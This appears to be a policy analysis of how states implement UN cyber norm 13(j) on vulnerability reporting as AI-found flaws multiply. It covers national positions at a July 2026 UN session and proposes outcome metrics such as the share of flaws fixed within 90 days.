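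Pawlak and Rupp mapped 55 activities inside the EU that support the norms. For 13(j) they list seven kinds of activity, including national coordinators, rules for manufacturers, and advisories. They asked whether each measure fits a norm's aims and did not judge compliance. They found that the EU's implementation looks strongest where laws create duties and give somebody the power to enforce them. That power is an advantage over a UN checklist, because a regulator can demand records from a company that claims to handle reports properly.

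Few individual countries have published anything comparable. Pawlak and Rupp name Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom as having published papers on how they carry out the norms, although Russia's paper uses a different list of norms. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs a survey in which governments describe their progress and gaps. Only Czechia had published its answers when the study came out on 15 July 2026. Six days later, Canada told the UN that it had recently published its own.

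Governments also have a political reason to make these self-reports look good. Russia, Iran and Cuba argue that the UN pays too much attention to implementing existing norms and too little to writing new ones. Pawlak and Rupp suggest that states on the other side can respond by documenting what they already do. That is a legitimate use of the evidence, but a government trying to prove that the norms work has little reason to mention 1,560 unread reports. Vanuatu offered to describe its unfinished work candidly, and a self-report that includes failures would be much more convincing than a list of laws.

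The Geneva Manual sets out what companies, researchers and others outside government should each do to help carry out the norms, including on vulnerability reporting. It comes from the Geneva Dialogue, which Switzerland set up to bring these groups together. The manual is useful because 13(j) itself addresses only states. A government could use it to decide what to expect from a software company or a researcher, but not to measure what the government itself has done.

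### What states said in July 2026

The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026 and discussed the norms on 21 July. Speech-recognition software produced the UN's transcript, which is not an official record. The transcript of the EU's speech matches the EU's written statement in substance, but other parts contain errors. For example, at Morocco's turn to speak, the transcript gives the speaker's country as Bangladesh. The transcript is therefore more reliable for states' general positions than for their exact words.

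| Speaker | Priority | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| China | New norms | Norms on AI's effect on cybersecurity, including a barrier around frontier models, and on data, critical infrastructure and supply chains |
| Iran | New norms in parallel with existing ones | A draft from the chair that compiles states' proposals |
| Pacific Islands Forum | Existing norms | Guidance and help for states that are still building capacity |
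| South Korea | Existing norms | Further work to finish the checklist |
| Switzerland | Existing norms | Discussions built around realistic scenarios |
| Israel | Existing norms | A cautious redraft of the checklist, and better compliance before any new norms |

Other states were in between. Brazil thought there was room for both kinds of work as long as states agreed. Thailand was open to new norms if they didn't demand more than poorer states could manage.

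Three countries raised vulnerability disclosure. Italy said states should promote coordinated disclosure and give good-faith researchers clear legal safeguards. Albania presented its disclosure policy as a way of carrying out 13(j) and encouraged other states to support responsible disclosure. Costa Rica listed disclosure among the practical measures that should follow from the norms. None discussed what to do when there are more reports than anyone can handle.

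UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary of the session, records that delegates debating threats described AI as automating the discovery of vulnerabilities. But they mostly treated this as help for attackers. The previous year's final report had also raised a different AI issue, which IISD's summary describes as the need to secure AI systems and their training data. Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026) concludes that the report added little that was new.

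States have also kept vulnerability disclosure out of their agreed confidence-building measures, which are steps to reduce mistrust between governments. The 2024 list has eight measures, including a directory of national contacts and exchanges on protecting critical infrastructure. States did not adopt a 2025 proposal to add 13(j), and interface's March 2026 account still lists eight. This was a missed opportunity, because a state can show good faith by disclosing a flaw in software that a rival also uses, and it gives up fairly little by doing so.

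Two thematic groups will meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats and new technology that affect critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on building states' basic capacities. AI-found flaws fit both subjects, but agreement may be slow. In the previous day's transcript, also titled *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (United Nations, 2026), China objected to letting the chair choose topics based on which seemed to have more support.

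### Whether the existing norm is enough

The best argument for leaving 13(j) alone is that it already covers flaws found by AI. Brazil made a general version of this point in July, when it credited the norms' durability to their focus on actions rather than on particular technologies. States should encourage responsible reporting whether a person or a model found the flaw, and they can treat a sensible pace as part of being responsible. Negotiating also places a heavy burden on small states. Kiribati, for example, told the UN that it doesn't have delegates and experts to spare for reopening what states have already agreed.

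However, flexible wording also lets a state read the norm as exempting the flaws it finds itself. Better implementation of that reading wouldn't get any of those flaws fixed. States that put implementation first also need a way to tell when it is good enough, or they could postpone new norms forever. Kiribati suggested a reasonable limit. The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, each with a review conference where states could decide from experience whether they need anything more.

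### Whether to update the guidance

States could instead keep the norm's wording and improve the advice on how to follow it. The EU wants the checklist to be a living document, and the draft allows for periodic updates. The 2021 guidance already includes the idea that vulnerabilities need prompt attention, so adding advice on pacing bulk reports, paying maintainers and sharing workarounds would be a small step. States could also add advice on reviewing their own AI-found flaws in bulk.

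Agreement at the UN would still be difficult. States couldn't advance even the present draft in 2025. Iran now wants any negotiations on it to proceed alongside a process for writing new norms, so a dispute about new norms could hold up the checklist. A state could also ignore even better advice without breaking a commitment.

Regional organisations can update their own guidance without waiting for the whole UN. The African Union is already writing guidelines on the norms and could include a few numerical measures from the start. ASEAN could add them to its existing list.

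### Whether states need a new norm

Supporters of a new norm can argue that better advice on 13(j) isn't enough, because 13(j) doesn't oblige states to disclose the vulnerabilities they discover themselves. Under a new norm, states could be expected to disclose the flaws they find unless they decide otherwise in a documented review. A state with no review process would then clearly fall short of the norm.

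The main objection is that states with hacking units would have to agree to a new norm. Earlier proposals on product makers' duties and on protecting researchers threatened those states much less and still failed to win consensus. Even if the new norm passed, it would probably be voluntary too. Cuba wants a binding treaty because voluntary norms depend on political will. Ukraine replied to that kind of argument by pointing out that the UN Charter is binding and Russia violates it anyway.

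China and Iran both asked for new norms in July. China's proposal on AI was about guarding against the risks of frontier models, and Iran's priorities were data security, the accountability of private companies, and the use of ICTs for economic coercion. Neither proposed that states disclose the flaws they find, so negotiating new norms could take years and still leave this gap.

Updating the guidance is the best place to start, because regional groups can do it soon and the resulting figures would show how serious the remaining gaps are. A norm on states' own flaws is still worth proposing at the review conference, because advice on handling other people's reports would not replace it.

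### Tests that measure results

A useful test should give a state a worse score when reports pile up. Some such tests are possible with existing data, though most of the data describe software projects or all the computers in a country rather than governments.

| Test | Data that exist | What they can support now |
|---|---|---|
| Share of confirmed flaws fixed within 90 days of the report | Anthropic's dashboard and public ledger | A rough worldwide picture for one finder's reports, but no ranking of countries |
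| Share of reports answered within a week | Anthropic's count of acknowledged reports; any records that national coordinators keep | Little, until coordinators publish their records |
| Days from a fix to a national alert with a remedy | Dated public advisories | A comparison of countries that publish them |
| Share of exposed servers patched after a week | Internet scans, such as those by Censys | A comparison of countries, one flaw at a time |
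| Flaws the government disclosed and kept | The US total of 39 disclosed in 2023 | Almost nothing, as the number kept is secret |
| Help given to other states | Lists of training and aid programmes | A count of programmes, but not of their results |

The share of flaws fixed within 90 days is a much fairer measure than the average time to fix, which leaves out flaws that are still open. Suppose researchers report 100 real flaws in each of two countries' government websites. The first country fixes 30 of them, in ten days on average, and leaves the other 70 open. The second fixes 90 within 90 days, in 40 days on average. By average time to fix, the first country looks four times as fast, but it fixed only 30% of its flaws within 90 days, compared with 90% for the second.

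This test works best for a government's own systems. An open-source project may have maintainers in a dozen countries, so nobody can assign its backlog to one government. For shared software, a better test is how much money or engineers' time each government has contributed to fixing flaws.

The share of reports answered is the easiest figure for a government to produce, because its coordinator only has to keep a log. Anthropic's count of acknowledged reports can't replace such logs, because it covers maintainers around the world and doesn't show which governments do well. States already have a model for an outside check in the UN's directory of national contacts, which uses "ping" messages to test whether contacts reply. Someone could similarly send every national coordinator a clearly marked test report. A reply would show only that a person reads the messages, but for some countries even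 that would be new information.

Dated alerts are the best existing evidence of whether states share remedies. CISA warned about the Java flaw on the night Oracle released the fix. Anyone could count how many days other national teams took to issue an alert about the same flaw, and check whether their alerts included a workaround. This comparison is fairest for a flaw that affects many countries, since a team has no reason to issue an alert about software that nobody in its country uses.

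Scans of exposed servers come closest to measuring whether threats are being limited, which is the norm's purpose. After the PHP flaws became public, for example, scans showed that operators in the United States had patched much faster than those in China. But private companies run most of these servers, and a government has limited influence over how quickly they patch. Patching speed is most useful as a measure when it changes, for instance after a government starts phoning operators about urgent flaws.

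Governments' decisions to keep flaws secret are the hardest to test. A state could publish how many flaws it reviewed, disclosed and kept, and how long it had kept them, without describing any of them. But outsiders couldn't check the totals. For now, they can check only whether a state has published a process for making these decisions.

Richer states could also report the results of their help. Pawlak and Rupp found EU projects in eight areas of cybersecurity aid, but a project can end with a workshop and no lasting change. A better measure is how many countries gained a coordinator that still answers reports two years later. States could also count the requests for help they received and how many they met.

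Governments could manipulate most of these figures. An automatic reply would bring the share of answered reports to 100%, and a country that frightened researchers away would have few reported flaws to fix. Each coordinator should therefore publish at least four numbers together: reports received, reports answered by a person within a week, flaws confirmed, and flaws fixed within 90 days. A sudden fall in reports would then be a warning sign rather than a success. Because a new AI model can double the number of reports in a few months, coordinators should publish these numbers every quarter.

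Small states shouldn't have to match the scores of large ones. A country that has just set up its first response team, with three people, could fairly compare its numbers with those from the year before. If the team's backlog grows even though it answers more reports each quarter, the figures are evidence that it needs help, and richer states would find it harder to claim they didn't know.
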